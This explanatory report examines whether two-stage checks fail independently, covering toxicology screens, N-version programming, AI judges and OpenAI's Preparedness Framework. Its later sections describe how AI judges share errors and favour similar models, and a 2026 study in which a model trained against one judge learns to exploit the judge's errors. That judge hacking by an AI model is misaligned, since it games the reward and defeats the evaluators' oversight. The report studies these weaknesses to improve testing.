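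The other remedy is to use a different readout. Some laboratories add a second luciferase, taken from the sea pansy, a marine animal. This enzyme is unrelated to the firefly one and uses a different fuel, so a chemical that affects one is less likely to affect the other. An assay without luciferase is better, although every readout has its own artefacts. *Evaluation of Firefly and Renilla Luciferase Inhibition in Reporter-Gene Assays* estimates that about 53% of assays rely on fluorescence and 21% on luminescence, the category that includes luciferase. A chemical that fluoresces can produce a false hit in a fluorescence assay, but it would also have to interfere with luciferase to produce false hits in both types of assay.

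Finding the same activity in several related chemicals is weaker confirmation than it seems. Chemists often take a systematic relationship between a molecule's structure and its activity as a good sign, but *Chalcones inhibit firefly bioluminescence dependent on A and B-ring substitution pattern* shows that luciferase inhibition can also follow such a pattern within a family of plant compounds. The research group was looking for chalcones that promote neuron growth and had adopted a luciferase assay because it was more convenient than immunostaining, which is slow and expensive.

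The R16b researchers used structure more convincingly. They were looking for drugs against ricin and a Shiga toxin, both of which stop cells from making proteins. Their compounds ranked differently against the two toxins, although both assays used luciferase under the same conditions. If the compounds had acted only on luciferase, the rankings should have been similar. The compounds also protected up to 20% of cells from the toxins in an assay without luciferase. This modest protection is better evidence than the rankings because an effect on luciferase could not have caused it.

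### False hits from dying cells

Changing the readout does not help when the chemical is poisoning the cells. Judson and colleagues found that as a dose approaches the level that kills cells, many unrelated stress responses start simultaneously and set off assays for receptors the chemical does not act on. This is the most common cause of false positives in their data. A fluorescence assay and a luciferase assay can both give a false hit for this reason, even though they use different kinds of light.

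The researchers dealt with this by comparing doses. For each chemical, they found the typical concentration that harmed cells and calculated how far below it each hit occurred:

Z = (log C₁ − log C₂) / 0.26

Here C₁ is the median AC50 in the cell-death assays that the chemical triggered, C₂ is its AC50 in the assay of interest, and 0.26 is a typical spread among cell-death results on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Suppose a chemical harms cells at 30 micromolar. A hit at 20 micromolar has a Z of about 0.7 and is probably a side effect of that harm, while a hit at 1 micromolar has a Z of about 5.7 and is much more likely to be real.

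This filter can also remove real effects. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute's presentation *ToxCast Continued* (2026) warns that it may hide hormonal activity in chemicals that are highly toxic to cells. If a chemical activates the oestrogen receptor and kills cells at similar doses, the comparison would count against a true result.

### The oestrogen-receptor model

Judson and colleagues built their model around the steps that follow when oestrogen binds to its receptor. Three of the 18 assays measure binding, six test whether receptors pair up, and two test whether they attach to DNA. Another two measure the RNA that cells copy from a gene, two measure the resulting protein, and one measures cell growth. The last two detect chemicals that block the receptor.

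A chemical that activates the receptor should affect most of these assays, while an artefact should affect only those with a particular weakness. For example, a chemical that damages proteins could dislodge the radioactive oestrogen in all three binding assays but have no similar effect in the assays that use whole cells. To represent such artefacts, the model includes imaginary "pseudo-receptors", each connected only to assays that use the same technology or to a single assay. It predicts the signal in assay i as

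Aᵢ = Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is how strongly the chemical activates receptor or pseudo-receptor j, and Fᵢⱼ is 1 if j affects assay i and 0 if it does not. At each concentration, a computer finds the values of R that best match the measured signals, with a penalty for solutions that activate many receptors at once. If activity in a single pseudo-receptor explains the pattern, the model attributes the signal to interference.

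According to Browne and colleagues' list, 12 of the 18 assays end in a fluorescence measurement. The other six measure radioactivity, luciferase light or cell growth. The assays differ more in biology than in readout, so a fluorescent chemical could affect most of them, leaving only six to expose the error.

Of the 1,812 chemicals, 133 (7%) scored at least 0.1 for activating the receptor. Another 276 (15%) had lower scores that Browne and colleagues considered inconclusive, and 1,403 showed no activity. The team compared the scores with earlier research on the effects of three sets of chemicals. The table counts any score above zero as positive and includes a later correction.

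| Comparison | Active chemicals flagged | Inactive chemicals cleared | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory reference chemicals | 26 of 28 | 11 of 12 | 93% |
| Chemicals with repeated rodent results | 29 of 30 | 8 of 13 | 86% |
| All chemicals with a suitable rodent study | 52 of 57 | 33 of 48 | 81% |

In *Correction to Screening Chemicals for Estrogen Receptor Bioactivity Using a Computational Model*, Browne, Judson and colleagues (2017) lowered the last figure from 84% to 81% after finding a rounding error. The corrected counts add up to 105 chemicals, not the 103 given in the text, but the accuracy is 81% either way.

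The team also compared the model's results with Tier 1 results for 49 pesticide chemicals. They matched for 84% of the chemicals, or for all of them excluding inconclusive scores. But none of the 49 was clearly active, so this comparison provides no evidence that the model can find an active chemical.

The model wrongly flagged 15 of the 48 inactive chemicals in the rodent studies, or 31%. That rate cannot apply to the whole library, because only 23% of the library scored above zero, including the true positives. Researchers probably chose to study chemicals they already suspected of acting like oestrogen, and inactive chemicals that resemble oestrogen are harder to classify correctly than typical ones. The model's specificity in ordinary use is therefore probably better than this comparison suggests.

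It is less clear how much the model's complexity improves predictions of the animal results. *Predictive endocrine testing in the 21st century* describes an earlier score with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 65% against uterotrophic data. The corrected figures for the newer model are 91% and 69%. This comparison is rough because the sets of chemicals may differ, but it suggests a small gain.

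### Misses that more assays cannot fix

Adding more assays on the same kind of plate does not help when a chemical never reaches the cells. Octamethylcyclotetrasiloxane, a silicone compound, made the uterus grow in all three suitable animal studies but scored 0 in the model. It evaporates easily, and Browne and colleagues suspect that the wells contained less of it than intended. If so, the problem would have affected every assay on the plates.

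Other chemicals act in ways the model was not designed to detect. TURI's example is DEHP, a phthalate used to soften plastic, which scores 0 and tests negative in the uterotrophic test but can interfere with male hormones. According to TURI, DEHP reduces the testosterone that reaches the receptor, and the model also misses the substances the body converts DEHP into. ToxCast already includes a hormone production assay that could help, but the receptor models do not use it.

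EPA researchers are developing a test for effects on thyroid hormones that is closer to the outcome that matters. In *Predictivity Assessment of the Human Thyroid Microtissue Assay*, Pereira (2026) points out that existing cell and protein assays measure a chemical's first contact with a molecule but don't show whether the thyroid then makes less hormone. Pereira's orthogonal assay uses small pieces of human thyroid tissue.

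### How EPA used the model

In 2015, EPA began to accept the model's results for the 1,812 chemicals in place of three Tier 1 tests: receptor binding, receptor activation in cells, and the uterotrophic test. The fast screen could therefore replace part of the stage that would otherwise have checked its results.

Browne and colleagues argued that one more binding or activation test would add little to 18 assays that already included several of each. This is a good argument for dropping those two tests, since a near copy of an earlier test is poor validation. It applies less well to the uterotrophic test, which uses a whole animal. The team responded that other Tier 1 tests would remain, including one that gives chemicals to young rats by mouth for 20 days. EPA scientists had developed the model and led its evaluation, although the agency also submitted it to outside peer review. The EU's 2018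 *Guidance for the identification of endocrine disruptors* later included the model in a strategy for investigating oestrogen activity.

The model has only partly replaced the old tests. In 2026, the three tests were still on EPA's list for Tier 1, and EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Chemical Screening and Testing Progress* described the model's output for more than 1,800 chemicals as "partial screening results". The wider programme has moved slowly. EPA (2025) reported that its inspector general had found limited progress in 2021 and that, in late 2024, the agency had demanded more hormone data on 24 pesticides. Manufacturers can respond by running new tests, citing existing data or asking for a waiver. By August 2026, EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP)* listed the work under the heading "Rebuilding" and provided an updated list of pesticides with adequate oestrogen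 and androgen data.

EPA is also under pressure to use fewer animals. National Law Review's *EPA Updates New Approach Methods to Replace Animal Testing for Chemical Assessments* (2026) reports that EPA approved 13 more non-animal methods in June 2026 and still aims to end testing on mammals by 2035. Scientists quoted in *Zeldin revives push to phase out animal testing* (Borst, 2026) described such replacements as cheaper but more limited. If EPA meets its target, it will have to confirm future screening results without rodent tests.

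### When the reference test is unreliable

Toxicologists regard the uterotrophic test as the gold standard for finding chemicals that act like oestrogen, but studies of the same chemical often disagree. Kleinstreuer and colleagues reviewed 670 articles and found 458 experiments that met six requirements based on official guidelines. Of the 70 chemicals with at least two such experiments, 18 (26%) had both positive and negative results.

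The 26% figure is not the error rate of a single experiment, because a chemical with dozens of studies has many more chances to produce a conflict than one with two. Some of the conflicts also have an explanation, since the studies of ten of the 18 chemicals differed substantially in design. For example, all eight positive studies of the preservative butylparaben injected it, while both negative studies gave it by mouth. These results are compatible if the body destroys much of the swallowed chemical before it can act.

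The remaining eight chemicals had conflicting results from studies with the same basic design. The most striking conflict was over bisphenol A, which is used in plastics. Among studies that injected it into young rats, one found an effect at 2 milligrams per kilogram a day, while another found none at 1,000. Some disagreements arose because the experiments were small. Two studies gave the synthetic oestrogen diethylstilbestrol at the same dose and measured uterine growth of about 30% and 20%, but only the larger increase was statistically significant.

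An unreliable reference test makes a good screen look worse. If the screen is right for a share a of chemicals and the reference test for a share r, and their errors are independent, they will agree on

a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

of the chemicals. A perfect screen would appear only 90% accurate beside a reference test that is right 90% of the time. If both are right 90% of the time, they agree on 82%, close to the 81% that Browne and colleagues found. But a perfect reference test and a screen that is right 81% of the time would fit the data equally well. Comparing the two tests cannot show which one is making the mistakes.

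Shared errors make the screen look better than it is. Some chemicals become active only after the liver changes them. The ToxCast cells can do this only to a limited extent, and in the usual uterotrophic design the chemical is injected under the skin, which avoids the first pass through the liver. Both tests can therefore miss the same chemical, and their agreement would count as a success for the model.

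A positive result from an unreliable test should raise confidence in a claim without settling it, and further independent positives should raise it more. For bisphenol A, 37 positive studies against six negative ones are strong evidence of an effect, even if journals are somewhat more likely to publish positive results. If a chemical has one positive study and one negative, the question remains unresolved, and researchers need to find out why the studies disagree.

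Browne and colleagues partly avoided the problem by creating a stricter list of chemicals with repeated results. The model's accuracy rose from 81% to 86% on this list. Some of the improvement probably came from removing mistakes in the animal data, but the list also leaves out many borderline chemicals, which are harder to classify.

Kleinstreuer and colleagues identified a further problem with cell assays, which they called "circular validation". Researchers had chosen the reference chemicals for new cell assays based on the chemicals' results in older ones, so a new assay could pass by repeating the old assays' mistakes. Reusing a small reference set creates a similar risk, because developers may adjust their methods in ways that work better on that set than on new chemicals. *Classification of estrogenic compounds* tested a later method, based on microscope images and machine learning,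 on the same 45 chemicals that Judson and colleagues had used.

### Two computer predictions under ICH M7

Drug manufacturing leaves traces of other chemicals in the product, and some could damage DNA and cause cancer. ICH M7, an international guideline for the pharmaceutical industry, allows companies to assess these impurities with computer programs when they have no experimental data. The programs predict the result of the Ames test, which uses bacteria that have lost the ability to make a nutrient they need. The bacteria can grow without the nutrient only if a mutation restores that ability.

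The guideline calls for two kinds of prediction. A rule-based program looks for molecular fragments that experts associate with DNA damage. A statistical program learns relationships between structure and test results from a large set of chemicals. If neither program raises an alert, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without testing it. If either does, the company can run a laboratory test or keep the impurity below a strict limit. The guideline also encourages expert review of the predictions.

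Under ICH M7, both programs examine every impurity, rather than one being used to validate the other's findings. The concern about shared errors is that both programs will wrongly clear a mutagen, whereas the usual concern in a two-stage protocol is that both tests will wrongly flag the same harmless chemical, allowing a false claim to survive.

*Mutagenicity Assessment Under ICH M7*, by the software company Instem, describes the two methods as "independent lines of evidence". They work differently, and one may catch what the other misses. But experts write many of their rules from published Ames results, and statistical programs are trained on similar collections. If nobody has tested a type of molecule, the expert rules may not cover it and the statistical program may have no close examples. Both methods also aim to predict the same bacterial test, so they may both clear a chemical that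 damages human DNA but not bacterial DNA.

Overlapping errors could greatly reduce the protection that a second program adds. Suppose two programs screen 100 mutagenic impurities and each misses 20. If their errors are independent, both will miss about four. If the second program misses half of the mutagens that the first one misses, ten get through. If both miss the same ones, all 20 get through and the second program adds no protection. *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge*, a white paper written to support the guideline, reports that at least 78% of the chemicals that companies' rule-based programs cleared were truly negative, and that adding expert review often raised this above 90%. These figures do not measure how often the two kinds of program miss the same mutagen.

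Oestrogen research provides a clearer example of shared training data. In *CERAPP*, 17 research groups combined 48 models that predict oestrogen-receptor activity from a molecule's structure. Most used the same training set of 1,677 chemicals from EPA. Combining the models can correct mistakes specific to one model, but a wrong label in the shared data could cause errors in every model trained on it. *Evaluation of OASIS QSAR Models* found that a model correctly identified a group of strong binders, but all of them were in its training set, so this is weak evidence that it would recognize a new one.

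A fair test of the two ICH M7 programs would use Ames results that were not used to write the rules or train the statistical program, perhaps from companies' private files. Researchers could then count the mutagens both programs missed and compare that number with the number expected if their errors were independent. For a particular impurity, running the Ames test is a more independent check, because it exposes bacteria to the actual substance and does not depend on earlier results for structurally similar chemicals.

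## Do separate checks fail separately? Experiments with programs and AI judges

Toxicologists seldom know how often two prediction programs miss the same mutagen. Software engineers can get such data more easily by running separately written programs on a million inputs, checking every output, and counting how often two are wrong on the same input. Researchers first did this on a large scale in the 1980s and have recently repeated it with AI systems.

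### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority's output. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will fail on one input in a million. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using paired programs to control the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg.

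Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether errors in separately written programs are independent. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

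The programs were very reliable. On average they failed on 0.07% of inputs, and six never failed. From each version's own failure rate pᵢ, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more should fail together if their errors were independent:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Here P₀ is the chance that no version fails, which is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), and P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails. The formula predicts that two or more versions will fail on about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of those inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed.

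Some pairs of programs were much worse. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs and one Irvine program on 936. If those failures were independent, the two would have failed together on about two inputs, but they did so on 325. Because the programs came from different universities, a shared teacher or classroom cannot explain this. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities.

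### Why the programs failed together

Some inputs are hard for everyone. One condition required the program to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end. More than one student, without copying, made the natural mistake of forgetting the second possibility.

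A model by Eckhardt and Lee, two researchers whom Knight and Leveson cite, shows why working alone is not enough. Let θ be the share of programmers who would get a particular input wrong. For two programmers picked at random, the chance that both fail on a random input is

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 99% of inputs cause no failures and that 7% of programs fail on each of the rest. The average failure rate is then 0.07%, as in the experiment, but two programs fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts.

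Programs can fail on the same input even when their faults are different. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) explains how this happens, sometimes with faults in unrelated parts of the programs. A reviewer who finds no common error in two programs can therefore still be wrong to conclude that they will fail separately.

Knight and Leveson also suggested that testing removes individual mistakes more easily than common ones. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. If they are right, errors that survive a first check are more likely than average to be ones that other people would also make.

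### The dispute over the result

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an originator of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiment had produced different results, with only one identical pair among 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance.

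About five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that a voting system depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs, which counting identical faults does not measure. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. Knight and Leveson's programs had also failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. A later NASA experiment, which one of the critics helped to run, tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence.

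Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, although nobody had tested whether a stricter process would reduce the overlap in failures. They did not claim that voting is useless, as some critics implied. In their experiment, the average failure rate was 0.07% for a single program and about 0.004% for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the group's rate would have been roughly 0.0001%.

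Engineers most need separate programs to fail independently when the software must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for such software, and that the arguments for assuming it without experiments are too weak.

### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

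Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents, which use a language model to write and run code. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with 115 inputs expected if the programs failed independently. One very poor program accounts for most of the 115, so the overlap among the others was greater than this comparison suggests. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, the count was 419, compared with about five expected. Many agents had made the same mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a given circle, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points form a long,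 thin triangle, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419, which was also the number of coincident failures among the Rust programs. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but apparently did not help when two of the three got the circle wrong.

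That experiment used a single problem. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 problems and 12 models, several of them fairly old. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking for the program in a different way made almost no difference. The programs' failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, which are often the inputs a second check is supposed to cover.

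### What shared errors do to the arithmetic

For an item that is not real, the chance that two tests both flag it is

(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) + c

where Sp₁ and Sp₂ are the tests' specificities and c is the covariance of their false positives. The covariance is zero when the errors are independent and positive when the tests tend to flag the same non-cases.

In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, the discovery stage wrongly flagged 98, and the validation stage confirmed about one of them. If 30% of the 98 had a cause that also produced a false positive on the second test every time, as a luciferase inhibitor might in two assays that use the same enzyme, all 29 of these would pass, along with about 1% of the other 69.

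| | Independent errors | Shared cause for 30% of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases confirmed | about 17 | about 17 |
| False positives confirmed | about 1 | about 30 |
| Share of confirmed claims that are real | 95% | 36% |

Almost two-thirds of the confirmed claims are now false, although each has passed two tests.

The shared cause also lowers the second test's overall specificity from 99% to 96%, because the test wrongly flags the 29 candidates with the shared cause and 1% of the other non-cases, about 39 of 980 in all. Testers could still believe the 99% figure if they had measured it on samples without the shared cause. The covariance is about 0.027, so the formula gives 0.10 × 0.04 + 0.027, or 3.1% of the 980 non-cases, which is the same 30.

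If the second test had a specificity of 99% across all 980 non-cases, it could wrongly flag only about ten of them. Even if the first test had flagged the same ten, 64% of the confirmed claims would be real. Testers therefore need to know how well the second test performs on the first test's false positives. In the shared-cause example, the second test correctly rejects only 69% of them.

Overlapping misses do much less damage. If both tests tend to miss the same real cases, the second test misses fewer of the cases the first one catches, so the pair can confirm 18 of the 20 instead of 17.

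### Language models as judges

AI developers and researchers often use a language model, called an AI judge, to grade another model's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. A tester might use one judge to find answers that seem to show a dangerous capability and another, from a different company, to confirm them. This is a real second check only if the two judges make different mistakes.

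*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average across all pairs was 60%. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random errors.

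Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But when a tempting wrong option attracts two judges, the second check fails for the same reason as the first.

Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. After Kim and colleagues accounted for accuracy and other features, models from the same developer agreed on their errors about two percentage points more often on HELM and seven on Hugging Face. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than sharing a developer. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their predicted agreement rose from 60% to about 74%. For no known reason, a few pairs almost always chose the same answer when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time.

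Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the link with accuracy. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer counts as wrong in the same way, and the best models will give the right answer most often.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated

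κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

They then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since the more similar models were often more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

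Kim and colleagues found a simple explanation for part of this. A judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct when another model gives it. Judges in their study therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They underrated more accurate models because they could not recognise right answers to questions they would have got wrong.

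Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. Harder questions did not seem to explain the trend, and the data cannot show what caused it. The models were openly available ones that are now old.

### Results for newer models and larger panels

The pattern also appears in 2026 studies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two answers and measured the correlation between their errors. Among frontier models, the most capable available, the correlation was 0.42 for judges from different providers and 0.40 for judges within Google's Gemini family, so changing the provider gave no extra independence. The correlation between a frontier judge and a judge with openly published weights was only 0.07.

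The covariance formula shows how much these correlations matter. If two judges each wrongly accept 10% of bad answers and their errors are independent, both will accept the same bad answer 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.07 raises this to 1.6%, and a correlation of 0.42 raises it to 4.8%. But a weaker judge usually makes more errors of its own, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that the panel with the most independent evidence did not always have the most accurate majority vote.

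Adding more judges soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation of their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent judges. However many judges testers add, the figure can never exceed 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. Often they had labelled something a contradiction when it was not. A unanimous vote on that panel was therefore much weaker evidence than it appeared to be.

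A different kind of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a faster and cheaper kind of AI judge, at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Both kinds tended to give lower marks than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed unwritten conventions. If so, the shared error came from the instructions, and a third judge given the same ones would probably make it too.

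The correlation is even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

Testers may be able to choose models that are more independent of each other by comparing their writing. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended questions from 38 models. For each pair of models, they compressed the answers separately and together. If two texts have similar patterns, a compression program needs little extra space to store the second. Tieman and Markou then used scrambled versions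 of the texts to remove the effect of how often each character appears.

On ten unrelated benchmarks, the least similar fifth of model pairs had about half as much excess overlap in their errors as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, where 0 means chance). Differences in the meaning of the answers had almost no effect. The overall relationship between similarity and shared errors was modest, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a panel more accurate.

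Repeatedly training a model to satisfy one judge can also teach it to exploit the judge's errors. In small experiments with mathematics problems, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that judges accepted a growing share of a model's answers, although the answers did not become detectably more accurate.

### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

Philosophers have long argued that agreement between different instruments is stronger evidence than agreement between repeated readings of one. Ian Hacking gave an example in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). If an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope show the same dots in images of a blood platelet, the dots are very probably in the platelet, because the two devices rely on unrelated physical processes and are very unlikely to produce the same artefact in the same places. The variety-of-evidence thesis is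 the general claim that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that the thesis can fail. In a simple version of their model, an instrument is either reliable, and always right, or unreliable, and gives random answers. The tester does not know which. Let r be the odds that an instrument is reliable and a the chance that an unreliable one reports a positive. Two positive results multiply the odds of the hypothesis by

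- 1 + r/a² if they come from the same instrument
- (1 + r/a)² if they come from two separate instruments

Two positives from the same instrument give stronger confirmation than one positive from each of two instruments whenever r + 2a is less than 1. Suppose each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, so r, the odds of reliability, is 0.25. Suppose also that an unreliable instrument reports a positive 10% of the time, so a is 0.1. Two positives from one instrument then multiply the odds that the claim is true by 26, while one positive from each of two instruments multiplies them by only about 12.

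An instrument that answers at random would produce two positives in a row only 1% of the time, so the repeated result is good evidence that the instrument works and therefore that both results are right. With two instruments, a positive from one is evidence that the other is reliable only because it makes the hypothesis more likely. The advantage of using one instrument twice disappears when the tester already trusts the instruments. If each instrument has an 80% chance of being reliable, two positives multiply the odds of the hypothesis by about 1,700 when they come from different instruments and by about 400 when they come from the same one.

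The argument holds if an unreliable instrument's errors are random on each reading, but many real errors repeat. If an unreliable instrument always gives the same answer about the same item, a second reading adds nothing, and two positives from it multiply the odds by 1 + r/a, which is only 3.5 in the first example. Two positives from separate instruments still multiply them by 12. Cross-reacting antibodies, luciferase inhibitors and the common mistakes of language models are mostly errors that repeat, so checking with a different method is usually better than repeating the first.

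Bovens and Hartmann's result still matters when a test is noisy and testers know little about its reliability. They may learn more by repeating the test to see whether its result is stable than by running a different one. In this model, two instruments with the same flaw count as one, even if different companies made them.

### Checking for dependence

Testers can measure dependence between the two stages if they know the true status of some items. For example, they can plant known false alarms among the candidates sent to the validation stage, much as federal agencies send blind samples to drug-testing laboratories. The best false alarms to plant are earlier candidates that passed the discovery stage but were later shown to be false by a reliable method, because easier ones would make the validation stage look better than it is.

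A few planted false alarms can be enough to reveal that two tests share a cause of error. In the shared-cause example, the second test confirms about 31% of the first test's false positives. If testers plant ten of these, there is a 97% chance that the second test will confirm at least one. If the errors were independent, that chance would be about 10%. Ruling out a smaller shared cause takes more planted items. Even if the second test rejects all of 60 planted false alarms, it could still be confirming up to about 5% of such items.

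Planted cases reveal only the kinds of error they contain. A set of fluent but wrong chemistry answers can show that two AI judges both trust confident writing, but it may not reveal that both misread a particular unit. Testers should also plant some real cases, because a second test that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Another precaution is blind review. Second-stage reviewers, whether people or models, should not know what the first stage concluded, and their batch should include some unflagged items so that they cannot assume every item looked suspicious. With AI judges, testers should leave the first judge's verdict and reasoning out of the second judge's instructions. Blind review stops one result from influencing the other, but it cannot remove other causes of shared errors. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment were told not to discuss their work,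 and their programs still failed on some of the same inputs.

The most direct check is to run both tests on the same set of known items and compare their errors. Nogueira and colleagues give a method for this. If the tests make F₁ and F₂ errors on T items, independence predicts an overlap of

E = F₁F₂ / T

Suppose there are 100 known non-cases, and the first test wrongly flags 20 of them and the second 10. If the tests err independently, about two items should appear on both lists. Eight would be roughly five standard deviations above that, far too many to be chance. Testers can then examine those eight items for a common cause.

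For this comparison, testers have to send the second test the whole known set, including the items that the first one cleared. They should also compare the tests separately on easy and difficult items, as Nogueira and colleagues did, because two tests can share errors just because some items are hard. Knowing why the tests share errors may help testers choose a better second test, but it does not make the existing pair any safer, because the second test will still confirm the first one's mistakes.

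## AI developers' quick tests and in-depth assessments

AI developers release new models too often to put each one through months of expert testing. Several have therefore written two-stage testing into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model has one. Every major model gets quick tests, and experts examine the models whose results look worrying. The frameworks differ in what triggers an in-depth assessment and in how much discretion the company keeps.

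### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical capability if it meaningfully helps someone with only basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. A model can reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

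1. Every model that the framework covers goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for them in advance. A score above one of these suggests that the model may have reached High or Critical.
2. The results go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
3. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive".
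4. A deep dive can include attempts by specialists to draw out harmful behaviour, consultations with experts, laboratory studies, or tests by outside organisations.
5. The group makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI fixed the cutoffs for the automated tests in advance, as a good protocol requires, but the deep dive has no pass mark. The framework leaves the final determination to "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. A high score does not automatically lead to a deep dive, because the advisory group can decide it already knows enough. The framework also has no rule for cases where a deep dive contradicts the automated tests.

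According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), deep dives also help to ensure that the automated tests measure the right things. If some deep dives covered low-scoring models, they could reveal what the automated tests miss, like the random sample of unflagged candidates described earlier. The framework describes these checks of the automated tests as periodic but sets no schedule, and it does not commit OpenAI to including low-scoring models. Under the framework, the advisory group may recommend no further action when a model stays below the indicative thresholds.

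The first models that OpenAI released under this version were o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025. OpenAI reported that the advisory group had reviewed their results and found that neither reached High in any category.

OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework after the Hugging Face incident. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Two weeks later, the company was still applying the 2025 definition of Critical. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this requirement.

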